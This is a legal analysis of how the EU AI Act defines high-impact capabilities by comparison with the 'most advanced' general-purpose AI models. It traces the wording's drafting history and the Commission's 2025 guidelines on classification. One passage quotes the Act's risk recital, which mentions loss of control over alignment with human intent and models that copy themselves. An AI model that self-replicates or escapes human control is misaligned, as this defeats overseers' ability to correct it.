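# Which AI models count as the "most advanced" under the EU AI Act

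## What the definition says and what depends on it

The *Artificial Intelligence Act*, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its provisions start to apply in stages. Most of them concern AI systems, meaning finished tools and services such as software for sorting job applications. A separate chapter covers the models these systems are built on. These are large trained networks, like those behind ChatGPT or Gemini, that one company develops and many others build into their products. The chapter places extra duties on the providers of an upper tier of models, called "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Providers are, roughly, the companies that develop the models and market them under their own name.

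Membership of the upper tier depends mainly on the definition of high-impact capabilities. Point 64 on the European Commission's *Article 3* page defines these as capabilities that "match or exceed" those "recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI ...". The Act does not list these most advanced models or provide a method for finding them, and no article expressly assigns anyone to choose them.

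The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, amended the Act in July 2026 without filling the gap. It rewrote the definition of a "safety component" because the old one did not give providers enough clarity, but it left Article 3(64) and the classification rules that depend on it unchanged.

### The comparison, word by word

Article 3(64) compares one model with a group of models. This report calls the model whose status is in doubt the *candidate model*, and the group it is compared with the *reference set*.

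Because the definition uses the words "match or exceed", a model that only equals the leading models meets it. It is unclear how close counts as equal, since the definition includes no margin and two runs of the same test on the same model can differ by a point or two.

"Recorded" limits the comparison to capabilities that someone has observed and documented, rather than what the leading models might be able to do in principle. The legislators did not specify who must record these capabilities or under what conditions. The European Commission's *Recital 111*, in the preamble, does acknowledge that the full range of a model's capabilities may become clearer only after it reaches the market or once businesses start to work with it.

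"Most advanced" describes a plural noun, which suggests a group of models. The definition doesn't specify how large the group is or what the models must be advanced at.

Article 3(63) defines a "general-purpose AI model" as one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into many downstream systems or applications. A chess program stronger than any human is therefore outside the reference set, because it does only one thing. General-purpose models are typically trained on large amounts of data by self-supervision (learning to predict parts of the data from other parts), but the definition doesn't require this. It excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market.

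Article 3(64) does not specify when the comparison happens or on whose market the most advanced models must be available.

### Two routes to the upper tier

Article 3(65) builds on this definition to define systemic risk as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models. A risk that any weak model could equally create is therefore excluded. The risk must also have a significant impact on the Union market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model to the many products that contain it.

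The European Commission's *Article 51* page lists two ways for a model to enter the upper tier. The first is to have high-impact capabilities, which evaluators must assess with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". The second is for the Commission to decide that the model has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a body of independent experts.

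For such a decision the Commission must weigh seven criteria, which the compliance firm Holistic AI's *Annex XIII* page reproduces. They are:

- the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the amount of computation used for training, or stand-ins for it such as cost, time or energy;
- the kinds of input and output, from text to biological sequences;
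- results on benchmarks and evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use;
- reach in the internal market, with a presumption of high impact once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access;
- the number of registered end-users.

To designate a model based on its capabilities, the Commission has to find them *equivalent* to high-impact ones, so the decision still depends on a comparison with the most advanced models. But a widely used model could in principle enter the upper tier because of its customer base, regardless of how capable the most advanced models are.

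Comparing capabilities is hard, so the legislators added a threshold based on computation. Under Article 51(2), a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) floating-point operations. A floating-point operation is a single piece of arithmetic on numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. Under Recital 111, the count includes the main training run as well as the computation used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data.

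Under Article 51(3), the Commission must amend the thresholds, and supplement benchmarks and indicators, when this is necessary to keep up with the state of the art. It does so by delegated act, a measure that changes non-essential parts of a law under a power that Parliament and the Council have given the Commission. In the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, the threshold was still 10^25. The Commission cannot use this power to change the definition in Article 3(64), though new benchmarks could do much to clarify what the definition means in practice.

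Classification gives a provider ongoing duties and greater exposure to fines. Holistic AI's *Article 55* page says the provider must evaluate the model using state-of-the-art protocols, including documented adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave). The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks at Union level, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. An Arabic news report, Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), adds that the provider must protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack, and that the documentation exemptions for some open-source models do not apply in the upper tier. Many providers rely on a voluntary code of practice to show compliance. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI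 Code of Practice* (2026), signatories must assign four kinds of risk responsibility within the company (oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance) and back them with staff, money and computing power. The Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. Arab48 reported that by October it was reviewing answers from more than 30 companies about their safety and security measures, although its requests for information do not imply that any of them broke the law.

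### Where the reference set decides the outcome

Many models will be classified without anyone having to identify the reference set. If a provider trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations, notifies the Commission and accepts the status, the presumption is enough to classify the model. The classification depends on the reference set when a provider disputes the presumption or when no presumption applies.

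According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the high-impact condition, or of learning that it will. To dispute the classification, the provider may submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" with the notification that the model's specific characteristics make it an exception that presents no systemic risks. If the arguments don't persuade the Commission, the model stays in the upper tier.

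Article 52(2) is awkwardly drafted. Read literally, it lets a provider accept that its model meets the high-impact condition and argue only that the model presents no systemic risk. Yet systemic risk is by definition specific to high-impact capabilities, so a provider that proves its model lacks those capabilities has also proved that it presents no systemic risk. The Commission appears to accept arguments that a model lacks them. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, summarises the Commission's guidelines and describes a provider above the threshold contesting the classification on the basis of the model's capabilities.

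Such a provider has to show that its model falls short of the most advanced ones, and how hard that is depends on which models count as the most advanced. Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10^25 operations and finds that it ranks ninth in the world on a broad set of tests. The company has a good case if only the top two models count, but no case if the top ten do.

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities, but it does not presume that a model below that threshold lacks them. Recital 111 describes training computation as only "one of the relevant approximations" for capability and accounts for algorithmic improvements, which let developers get the same performance from less computation. A model trained with 6 × 10^24 operations may therefore belong in the upper tier because of its capabilities. Its provider has the same two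 weeks to notify the Commission. A provider above the threshold can calculate its training computation in advance, but this provider has to compare its model with other companies' models without knowing which of them count as the most advanced. If it wrongly concludes that its model does not qualify and fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model under Article 52(1).

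### A test by rank

Article 3(64) sets a relative threshold. It works like a rule that applies to "the fastest cars on the road", where whether a car is covered depends on how fast the other cars are. Most legal thresholds are absolute, such as a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour, which stays the same however fast other people drive.

A simplified version shows them. Assume that a single score captures the capability of each model, and that four models score 90, 88, 70 and 50. To apply the definition, a regulator would

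1. rank the models by score;
2. cut the ranking somewhere and call the models above the cut the reference set;
3. take the lowest score in that set as the line, L;
4. classify a candidate with score c as having high-impact capabilities if c ≥ L.

L is 90 if the cut comes after the first model, 88 if it comes after the second, and 70 if it comes after the third. A candidate that scores 75 therefore has high-impact capabilities only under the third cut. The definition outlines steps 1 and 4, but the position of the cut has to come from another source.

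This procedure is circular, because identifying high-impact capabilities requires looking at the most advanced models, and finding those models requires ranking models by capability. The circularity is not a problem if the ranking uses an independent measure, such as an average over agreed benchmarks. But Article 3(64) names no measure, and the reference to tools and benchmarks in Article 51(1) concerns evaluating the candidate model, not choosing the models it is compared with. The choice of measure matters because one model may lead in biology and another in programming, and which is "most advanced" then depends on how the two fields are weighted. Whoever picks the measure and sets the cutoff therefore determines much of the definition's legal content.

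The leading model qualifies whatever they pick. L is the score of a model in the set, and no model scores higher than the leader, so the leader's score is at least L. This result depends on the word "match". If the definition required a candidate to exceed the most advanced models, it would exclude the leader, which cannot exceed itself.

The set is therefore never empty while any general-purpose model exists. If every developer withdrew its strong models and left only a mediocre writing assistant, that assistant would be the most advanced model available and would have high-impact capabilities as Article 3(64) defines them. This fits poorly with the reasoning in Recital 111 that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities", because a model can be ahead of the others without being highly capable. The definition picks out highly capable models only as long as the best models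 are powerful, which was a safe assumption for the legislators in 2024 and is a safer one now. To avoid having a harmless leading model classified as one with systemic risk, its provider would have to use the procedure in Article 52(2), where it bears the burden of proof and succeeds only "exceptionally".

### Who can settle the meaning

The European Commission enforces these rules and has published its interpretation of them in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which do not bind the courts. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the rules authoritatively. A question about Article 3(64) could reach the Court if a national court asks for a preliminary ruling or a provider challenges a Commission decision on its model.

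The Court interprets a provision by looking at its wording, context and purpose. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) does the same in a copyright case about Google's Gemini chatbot, with a section on the "textual, contextual and purposive interpretation" of an exception for data mining. (An Advocate General advises the Court before it decides, but the advice is not binding.) The European Commission report on the code of practice also uses this method and considers two general principles, proportionality and *effet utile*, the preference for a reading that gives a rule practical effect. The versions in all 24 official languages have equal authority, so an argument that depends on a shade of meaning in the English "recorded" is weak if the other versions do not share it.

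The method gives no quick answer for Article 3(64). The wording is sparse. The context includes Recital 111, which emphasises particularly high capabilities, and a compute threshold that the Commission must keep in line with the state of the art. The purposes in Article 1(1) include a well-functioning internal market, the uptake of trustworthy AI, and a high level of protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. The protective aim favours a low cutoff that covers more models. A provider could answer that the internal market needs a cutoff that companies can identify in advance.

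As of November 2026, the Court does not appear to have ruled on Article 3(64). In May 2026 the standards specialist Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, identified two Bulgarian references as the first cases, to his knowledge, to invoke the Act's substantive provisions. Both involve Article 86, on the right to an explanation of certain automated decisions. One, *Request for a preliminary ruling from the Sofiyski rayonen sad (Bulgaria)* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025), arose from a mobile operator's automated invoices. The first question in the other, according to EU Law Radar, is whether software that helped a court expert prepare his report is a high-risk AI system. Both cases concern the use of automated systems rather than the ranking of frontier models.

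Four questions about the reference set therefore remain open:

- Can a model belong to it while its developer uses the model only in-house and supplies it to no outside customer?
- Can a model belong to it if customers in the United States or China can buy access and customers in the Union cannot?
- Whose measurements, made under what conditions, turn something a model can do into a "recorded" capability?
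- How many models can be among the most advanced at once, and how far below the leader does the line then fall?

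## Where the wording came from

The drafting history of Article 3(64) helps only a little with these questions. In 2023, governments and AI companies wrote several definitions of "frontier" AI, meaning roughly the strongest models of the day. Late that year, the Act's negotiators settled on similar wording. Some of the earlier texts are more specific than the Act. One refers to released models and names five of them.

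### Definitions of frontier AI before the Act

In July 2023, several AI companies made voluntary commitments to the US government, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies promised, for example, to test major new models for dangerous capabilities and to let outsiders test them too. Commitments about particular models applied only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". As examples of that frontier, the text refers to "any currently released models" and names OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for images, OpenAI's DALL-E 2. The word "including" introduces the names, so the list was not exhaustive.

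These commitments did not cover a new model that only equalled GPT-4, as the think tank CNAS (2023) pointed out that month. The gap is understandable in a scheme for future models, but a law with the same wording would not cover the leading models already on sale.

A second round of commitments, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), followed in September and set a different threshold. It covered models more powerful than the "current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment", so each company compared its new models with its own best one. A company well behind OpenAI had to apply the commitments to its next improvement, even if GPT-4 was still far ahead. Because the wording is "produced" rather than "released", a company's best model could be one it had never released.

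Also in July, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body for the safety of such models. Their joint announcement, OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023), defines frontier models as large, versatile models that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". "Existing" is broader than "released", because it also covers models that a company has trained but not released. The founders presumably meant to compare each new model with earlier ones. Read literally, the definition excludes every existing model, because none can exceed the most advanced existing ones. The founders cannot have meant that, as they opened membership to organisations that "develop and deploy frontier models".

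The British government avoided this problem in its definition for the AI safety summit it held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The law firm Pinsent Masons quoted the definition as covering highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), which 28 countries and the European Union agreed at the summit, uses the same words. Spain, France, Germany and Italy, all of which played a large part in the negotiations on the AI Act, also attended.

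The declaration doesn't list any models or mention their release. It also counts some narrow AI with harmful capabilities as frontier AI, while the Act's definition leaves narrow AI out. "Today's" could refer to November 2023 or to whatever day someone applies the definition. The governments had little reason to be more precise, because they took on no duties that depended on whether a particular model counted as frontier AI.

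### From "well above the average" to "most advanced"

Meanwhile, the European Parliament, the Council (which represents the member states' governments) and the Commission were negotiating the AI Act in three-way meetings called trilogues. Spain, which held the Council's rotating presidency, drafted compromises for the Council. Parliament wanted rules for all foundation models, then the usual term for large models that others build on.

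On 17 October 2023 the presidency circulated a paper that moved towards separate tiers, according to Euractiv's *AI Act* (2023). A joint industry statement, the European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), describes three tiers. The first sets transparency duties for all foundation models, and the second adds requirements for "very capable" ones. According to the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, the presidency also defined "high-impact" foundation models as models trained on large amounts of data, with "advanced complexity, capabilities and performance well above the average for foundation models", which can spread systemic risks.

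This standard compares a model with the typical model rather than the best one. Someone must also decide which foundation models go into the average and how far above it is "well above". Morgan Lewis' *European Trilogue Session on EU AI Act Concludes with Questions Remaining* (2023) noted that negotiators still had to define the criteria for "high impact" after the trilogue of 24 October.

Some participants instead proposed approaches based on fixed thresholds, which would not have required anyone to identify the world's most advanced models. Parliament's two lead negotiators, Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei, responded to the Council's ideas with four preliminary criteria that had firm thresholds, according to IAPP's *AI Act co-rapporteurs to pitch 'high-impact' criteria*. RCG, a science-policy organisation, suggested defining frontier models by both a training threshold set by benchmarking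 authorities and capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety.

France, Germany and Italy also opposed binding rules altogether. Stanford CRFM (2023), a research centre for foundation models, reported on 1 December that they wanted "mandatory self-regulation" with minimal requirements, while the Commission and the Spanish presidency favoured two tiers.

A presidency note of 28 November to the member states' ambassadors, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), already defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the ones "recorded in the most advanced general purpose AI models". Article 3(64) uses the same wording, except that it hyphenates "general-purpose".

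The presidency did not explain the phrase to the ambassadors. It told them that the proposal would initially classify models by "two quantitative thresholds", which the draft set at 10^26 operations of training computation and 10,000 registered business users in the Union. It also expected the Commission to keep the benchmarks up to date. The presidency seems to have relied on these numbers to sort models in practice, which may be why nobody wrote a procedure for identifying the most advanced ones.

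About a week later, negotiators had a revised draft, the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), in a version dated 6 December. The definition was the same, but the computation threshold had fallen tenfold to 10^25. The presumption based on business users had disappeared from the classification article. (A similar presumption is now in Annex XIII.)

Parliament and the Council of the European Union reached their deal on 9 December. The Council's press release that day described the stricter regime as one for "high impact" foundation models with "advanced complexity, capabilities, and performance well above the average", repeating the presidency's earlier language almost word for word. The "most advanced" definition was already in the presidency's note eleven days before the press release, so the lawyers did not tighten the standard after the deal.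 In February 2024 the Council updated the release to add the final compromise text.

The legislators then kept the definition and repeated it in Recital 111 without explaining it. The recital, as the European Commission reproduces it, adds that the thresholds and benchmarks used to apply the definition should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and associated systemic risk. A test that ranked models correctly but had no connection with risk would not meet this requirement.

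### The wordings side by side

| Text | Released or merely existing models | Named list or open class | Verb or other link |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | Released | Open class with five named examples | "more powerful than" |
| OpenAI and partners, July 2023 | Existing | Open class | "exceed", "present" |
| White House, September 2023 | Produced by the company itself, released or not | Open class, one model per company | "more powerful than", "produced" |
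| Spanish presidency, autumn 2023, quoted by AlgorithmWatch | Not stated | Open class, measured by its average | "well above" |
| UK government, Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | "Today's" models, release not mentioned | Open class | "match or exceed", "present" |
| Council of the EU, 28 November 2023 | Not stated | Open class | "match or exceed", "recorded" |
| Council of the European Union, press release, 9 December 2023 | Not stated | Open class, measured by its average | "well above" |
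| Final Act, Recital 111, European Commission | Not stated | Open class | "match or exceed", "recorded" |

### What follows from the changes

The change from "well above the average" to "most advanced" suggests a smaller group but does not guarantee one. The four models in the earlier example score 90, 88, 70 and 50, so their average is 74.5. If "well above" means at least ten points above, the threshold is 84.5 and two models pass. If developers then publish six small models that score 20 each, the average drops to 41.8 and the threshold to 51.8, so the model that scores 70 also passes without having improved. A threshold set at the second-best model's score would stay at 88 however many weak models appeared. But if the regulator counts the top three as "most advanced", three of the original four models pass, one more than under the "well above the average" test.

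The change therefore had a clearer effect on what moves the threshold than on how many models are above it. The presidency's earlier wording could have put strong but unexceptional models in the upper tier if many small models were released. Under the final wording, the threshold rises as the best models improve, so a model can fall below it without getting any worse.

The tenfold cut in the computation threshold is evidence that the drafters did not mean a very small group of models. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations was below the threshold on 28 November and above it on 6 December, while the definition stayed the same. If the drafters had thought that only one or two models in the world could have high-impact capabilities, lowering the threshold would have been an odd way to identify them. However, the threshold creates only a presumption, and the drafters may have lowered it to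 get more providers to notify the Commission rather than to capture a particular group.

Under the White House's July wording, a new model had to be more powerful than *any* released model, so only the strongest one mattered. Adding Titan or PaLM 2 to the list changed nothing if GPT-4 was stronger. Replacing "exceed" with "match or exceed" had the side effect of making weaker models matter too. A new model could now qualify by matching a member of the group, so every weaker member could lower the threshold. The British formula introduced this problem along with the word "match", but legal duties depend on it only in the Act.

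A lawyer might also argue that the legislators deliberately replaced "present" with "recorded" because they wanted documented evidence of a capability rather than its mere existence. This inference holds only if the drafters started from a text containing "present" and changed the word for a reason. No published document appears to give that reason.

There is better evidence for the first fact. By 6 December the drafters had a recital on systemic risk that refers to "international approaches" and warns of "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The fourteen words of that warning appear in the same order in the Bletchley Declaration. The recital's other risks, including lower barriers to weapons development, control of physical systems and models that copy themselves, closely follow the White House commitments. Whoever wrote the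 recital almost certainly had both texts, or a text that copied them. The definition probably has the same origin, though similar wording does not prove borrowing, and the recital is in a later draft than the one of 28 November.

Even a proven link to the White House text would do little to settle whether unreleased models count. If the drafters knew that text, they had a formula limited to "currently released models" and did not use it, which a supporter of counting unreleased models can cite. But they did not use "existing" or "produced" either, and those words would have favoured including them. The wording is equally consistent with a decision to include unreleased models and with nobody having thought about them.

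The Court of Justice can consult drafting history when it interprets a provision, but the adopted text comes first. The presidency's note of 28 November, which was marked for limited distribution, is evidence of what the presidency proposed, not of what Parliament understood. The press release is even weaker evidence because no legislator voted on it and its description differs from the definition in the drafts. Recital 111 has more weight because the legislators adopted it along with the articles, but on this point it only repeats the definition.

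No negotiator appears to have publicly explained why the Act refers to the "most advanced" models or which ones the drafters had in mind. It is also unclear who wrote the phrase. Kutterer's *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes the December deal on these models as guided by both the Commission and the Spanish presidency's proposals. The 6 December draft marks its changes against a "Commission compromise proposal v2", so Commission officials wrote at least one version from those weeks and may have written the definition too.

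## The Commission's reading: a group that moves with the frontier

The drafters did not explain "most advanced", so in practice the European Commission's reading matters most, as the enforcer. Its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, dated 18 July 2025, set out that reading. Paragraphs 26 to 42 explain how a model enters the upper tier and how its provider can object.

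In paragraph 38, the Commission treats having high-impact capabilities as equivalent to being "amongst the 'most advanced models'". It expects the level a model must reach to change "as capabilities increase and risks evolve", and it denies that the definition refers to a fixed level. In paragraph 39, the Commission asks whether the model is among the most advanced "at the time of notification", a date that Article 3(64) does not specify.

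### A candidate that matches the group joins it

Article 3(64) compares a candidate model with a separate group, but on the Commission's reading, a candidate that matches the group belongs to it. In the earlier example, four models score 90, 88, 70 and 50. If the line falls just below the second model, a candidate that scores 89 has high-impact capabilities and also becomes the group's third member. The group then consists of exactly the models at or above the line.

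This tidies up the definition but doesn't settle where the line is, because the equivalence holds whether the line is at 90 or 70. It also makes any margin for "matching" hard to control. If the Commission accepts a score within two points as a match, a candidate with 86 matches the model with 88 and becomes one of the most advanced models. A candidate with 84 then matches that one, and after five such candidates the line is down to 78, even though none of the leading models has got worse. The Commission could prevent this by always measuring the margin from the leader, but the Guidelines contain no rule on margins.

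When the Commission quotes the definition, it leaves out the words "general-purpose AI" before "models". This is probably shorthand, because the whole passage is about general-purpose models and the Commission gives no sign of wanting a specialised biology model to set the standard.

### The case for a moving group

The wording favours the Commission's reading. "Most advanced" is a superlative without a date, and such a phrase normally refers to whatever is most advanced when the rule is applied. The main alternative is to compare models with those that led in 2024, when the legislators adopted the Act. The legislators could have fixed that comparison by naming those models or setting a minimum score, but they did neither.

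Article 51(3) also supports this reading, because it requires the Commission to keep the thresholds in line with the state of the art. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers that predates the Guidelines, explains that the Commission may update the compute threshold so that it continues "to single out the most advanced models", which could mean raising it. If "most advanced" meant a fixed level, algorithmic improvements could also make updates necessary, but those updates should only ever lower the threshold.

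In the same document, the Commission makes the best argument from purpose, which is that the most advanced models may create new kinds of risk because they push the state of the art. Developers and regulators have the least experience with these models, so it makes sense to examine them most closely. Letting the group move with the frontier also keeps the upper tier selective. When the Commission wrote the document, it counted only "a handful of companies" as developers of models with systemic risk. Under a standard fixed in 2024, almost every serious new model would eventually qualify, and small developers would take on duties designed for the largest ones.

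The weakness of this reading is that a model doesn't become safer when a competitor releases a better one. If a model that scores 88 can help someone attack a power grid, it can still do so when the leaders score 95. The Commission has two partial answers. The first is that society may adapt to a given level of capability, for example by fixing the software flaws that models of that level can find. The Commission lists "potential societal adaptation to increasingly advanced models" among the reasons why membership of the group may change. However, Article 3(64) does not mention adaptation, and adaptation may not keep pace with the frontier. The second is that the Commission can designate models individually. It accepts that some models below the state of the art may pose systemic risks "through reach, scalability, or scaffolding" (scaffolding is the software that developers build around a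 model). But this only helps if the Commission notices such a model and decides to designate it.

The questions and answers describe the upper tier in two ways, and the difference would matter if the leading models were withdrawn. One sentence defines the tier as the most advanced models "at that point in time". Another uses the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models "so far" as the comparison. If all capabilities recorded to date count, withdrawing the strongest models would not lower the threshold, and the mediocre writing assistant described earlier would not qualify. The Guidelines do not repeat "so far", so relying heavily on it would be risky.

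### How a provider contests the classification

The procedure starts with a notification, in which a provider above the compute threshold must give the Commission its estimate of the training computation, to two significant figures, and explain how it arrived at the number. The provider files the notification through EU SEND, the Commission's secure platform for documents, according to *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a Commission web page that accompanies the Guidelines.

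The Commission takes a narrower view of who has to notify than Article 52(1), which covers any model that meets the high-impact condition. In two footnotes, it states that only two events trigger the duty until it adopts a delegated act with new thresholds or benchmarks: reaching the compute threshold, and using a large amount of further computation to modify a model that already has high-impact capabilities. On this view, the provider of the model trained with 6 × 10^24 operations in the earlier example has no duty to notify, even if its model is among the best in the world. Under paragraph 27, it would still have all the other upper-tier duties. The Commission's help desk for the Act later described the duty more broadly, telling providers in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* to notify "when they know they are developing one of the most advanced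 models". A cautious provider just below the threshold would follow the broader version.

A provider that objects sends its arguments with this notification and must provide evidence against the presumption. It cannot rely on its safeguards to argue that a model with high-impact capabilities presents no systemic risk.

For an argument about capabilities, the provider should give the Commission what it knows at the time about the model's achieved or expected capabilities. This includes benchmark results or, if the model is unfinished, forecasts of them. A provider might base a forecast on a scaling analysis, which extrapolates from the scores of smaller models trained in the same way. The Commission also strongly advises providers to describe:

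- the architecture and the number of parameters;
- the number of training examples and how the provider selected and processed the data;
- the training techniques;
- the kinds of input and output;
- the tools the model is likely to use and the length of text it can handle at once.

All of this concerns the candidate model. The Guidelines do not specify what evidence the provider should submit about the models the candidate is compared with. A provider can cite rivals' published scores, but it cannot rerun their tests under its own conditions unless it has access to their models. It also cannot know whether the Commission is using the same list of rivals.

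The Commission then considers how far the training computation exceeds 10^25 operations, along with achieved or forecast benchmark scores and anything else that affects capability. A model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 operations therefore starts with a better case for not being among the most advanced than one trained with 8 × 10^25. But how far a model exceeds the threshold is a poor guide to how close it is to the frontier. If the leading developers train with 10^27 operations, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 has used five times the threshold but only a twentieth of the leaders' computation. Providers could make this argument, because the Commission promises to consider to what extent computation indicates that a model is among the most advanced.

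It is unclear how strong the provider's case must be. Under Article 52(3), as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Commission must reject the arguments if the provider could not demonstrate that its model presents no systemic risks. In paragraph 37 of the Guidelines, the Commission looks for substantiated arguments "manifestly calling into question this presumption". Casting obvious doubt on a presumption is easier than disproving it, so the Guidelines could be slightly more lenient than the Act. But "manifestly" could equally mean that close cases will fail. The law firm DLA Piper calls the criteria "qualitative and discretionary" and notes that it can be difficult to show that unexpected abilities will not emerge in a model.

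Before rejecting a provider's arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision, hear its response and give it access to the file, subject to confidentiality. The final decision must include reasons, whether or not the Commission accepts the arguments. The Guidelines set no deadline for the final decision.

Delay hurts the provider because objecting does not suspend its duties. If the Commission takes five months to accept the arguments, the provider has to meet the upper-tier requirements until it learns of the decision. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the duties apply from the moment the model met the high-impact condition. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the Guidelines, this is when the model meets the compute threshold, which can happen before training ends.

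A provider that wins must still notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, if it learns that such a change is coming, or if it discovers that the Commission relied on seriously incomplete or incorrect information. The Commission can then reverse its decision. It can also designate the model later under the criteria in Annex XIII.

### When the frontier moves before release

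Notification can come months before a model's release. Suppose the three models with the highest scores on a single measure of capability count as the most advanced. In January, a provider notifies the Commission of a model still in training and forecasts that it will score 77. The model does score 77 when the provider releases it in September, but competitors have released stronger models by then.

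| | January (notification) | September (release) |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of the three leading models | 80, 78, 76 | 91, 88, 85 |
| Line | 76 | 85 |
| Model that scores 77 | One point above the line | Eight points below the line |

Because the Guidelines use the January date, the provider's argument about capabilities fails, and the model is in the upper tier on the day of its release even though it is far behind the frontier by then. The argument would have succeeded easily if the Guidelines had used the September date.

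This happens because the Commission compares what the candidate will be able to do when it is finished with what other models can do now. As long as the frontier keeps rising, this makes classification more likely, and the effect grows with the time between notification and release. A provider cannot wait for the frontier to rise before notifying, because it must notify within two weeks.

The effect is larger when several developers train models at once. If six developers notify in January and each forecasts a score of at least 80, all six models are above the January line of 76 and enter the upper tier, even if only three of them lead the field by September. The number of models with systemic risk can therefore be much larger than the number at the frontier on any single day.

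There are still good reasons for the early date. The Act refers to capabilities "recorded" in the most advanced models, and in January nobody has recorded the capabilities of models that will appear in September. With a later date, the Commission would have to forecast the whole industry as well as the candidate model. Some upper-tier duties also apply during development, so a provider that learned its status only at release would learn it too late to meet them. Because the law is concerned with large-scale harm, it is arguably better to include a few models that turn out to be unremarkable than to miss one that turns out to be highly capable.

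Renotification is a harder case because the Guidelines do not settle which line applies. Suppose the provider in the example instead forecasts 74 in January, below the line of 76, and the Commission accepts its argument. Training then goes better than planned, and the finished model scores 79. Five points is presumably a substantial change, so the provider must notify again. If the Commission compares the new score with the January line, the model is now in the upper tier. If it treats the second notification as a new "time of notification" and uses the current line of 85, the model stays out. Using the current line fits better with a level that is supposed to move.

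It is also unclear how a model leaves the upper tier once others have overtaken it. The provider had to present its arguments against inclusion with the original notification. Article 52(5) lets a provider ask for reassessment, at the earliest six months after designation, but the European Commission describes this route only for models it has designated under Annex XIII. The Guidelines contain no equivalent for a model that entered because of its training computation. If the group moves with the frontier, a model that has fallen far behind no longer has high-impact capabilities and should drop out, but its provider has no obvious way to get that confirmed.

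Raising the compute threshold would solve part of this problem, because it would end the presumption for older and smaller models. Journalist Luca Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 operations in the following months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so. The longer the threshold stays unchanged, the more often the presumption will cover models that are not among the most advanced on the Commission's own reading, and the more providers will have reason to object.

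### What the Commission has not decided

The Guidelines name no model as one of the most advanced. They do not specify how many there are, how far behind the leader a model can be and still qualify, or which tests the Commission will use to compare them. They do not address whether an unreleased model, or one that customers in the Union cannot use, can be part of the group. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*, a law-firm memo, calls it unsurprising that there is no exhaustive list or method for determining systemic risk. DLA Piper thinks the Commission deliberately left the standard broad because it expects the standard to evolve. That explains why there is no permanent list, but not why the Commission could not publish a dated one or at least describe how it would draw one up.

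The Act does require a related list, of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. Under Article 52(6), the European Commission must ensure that this list is published and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets and intellectual property. The list would be the best public evidence of where the Commission draws the line. But it would mix models listed for their capabilities with any that the Commission had designated because of their reach. It would also include models whose providers had simply accepted the compute presumption, without anyone having compared those models with the leaders.

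As of autumn 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published this list or any decision on a contested classification, or to have revised the Guidelines. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law-firm update from July, gives two 2026 dates for guidelines on general-purpose AI, 28 April and 18 July. But the content it describes matches the 2025 text, and the second date is exactly one year after the real date, 18 July 2025, so both are probably mistakes.

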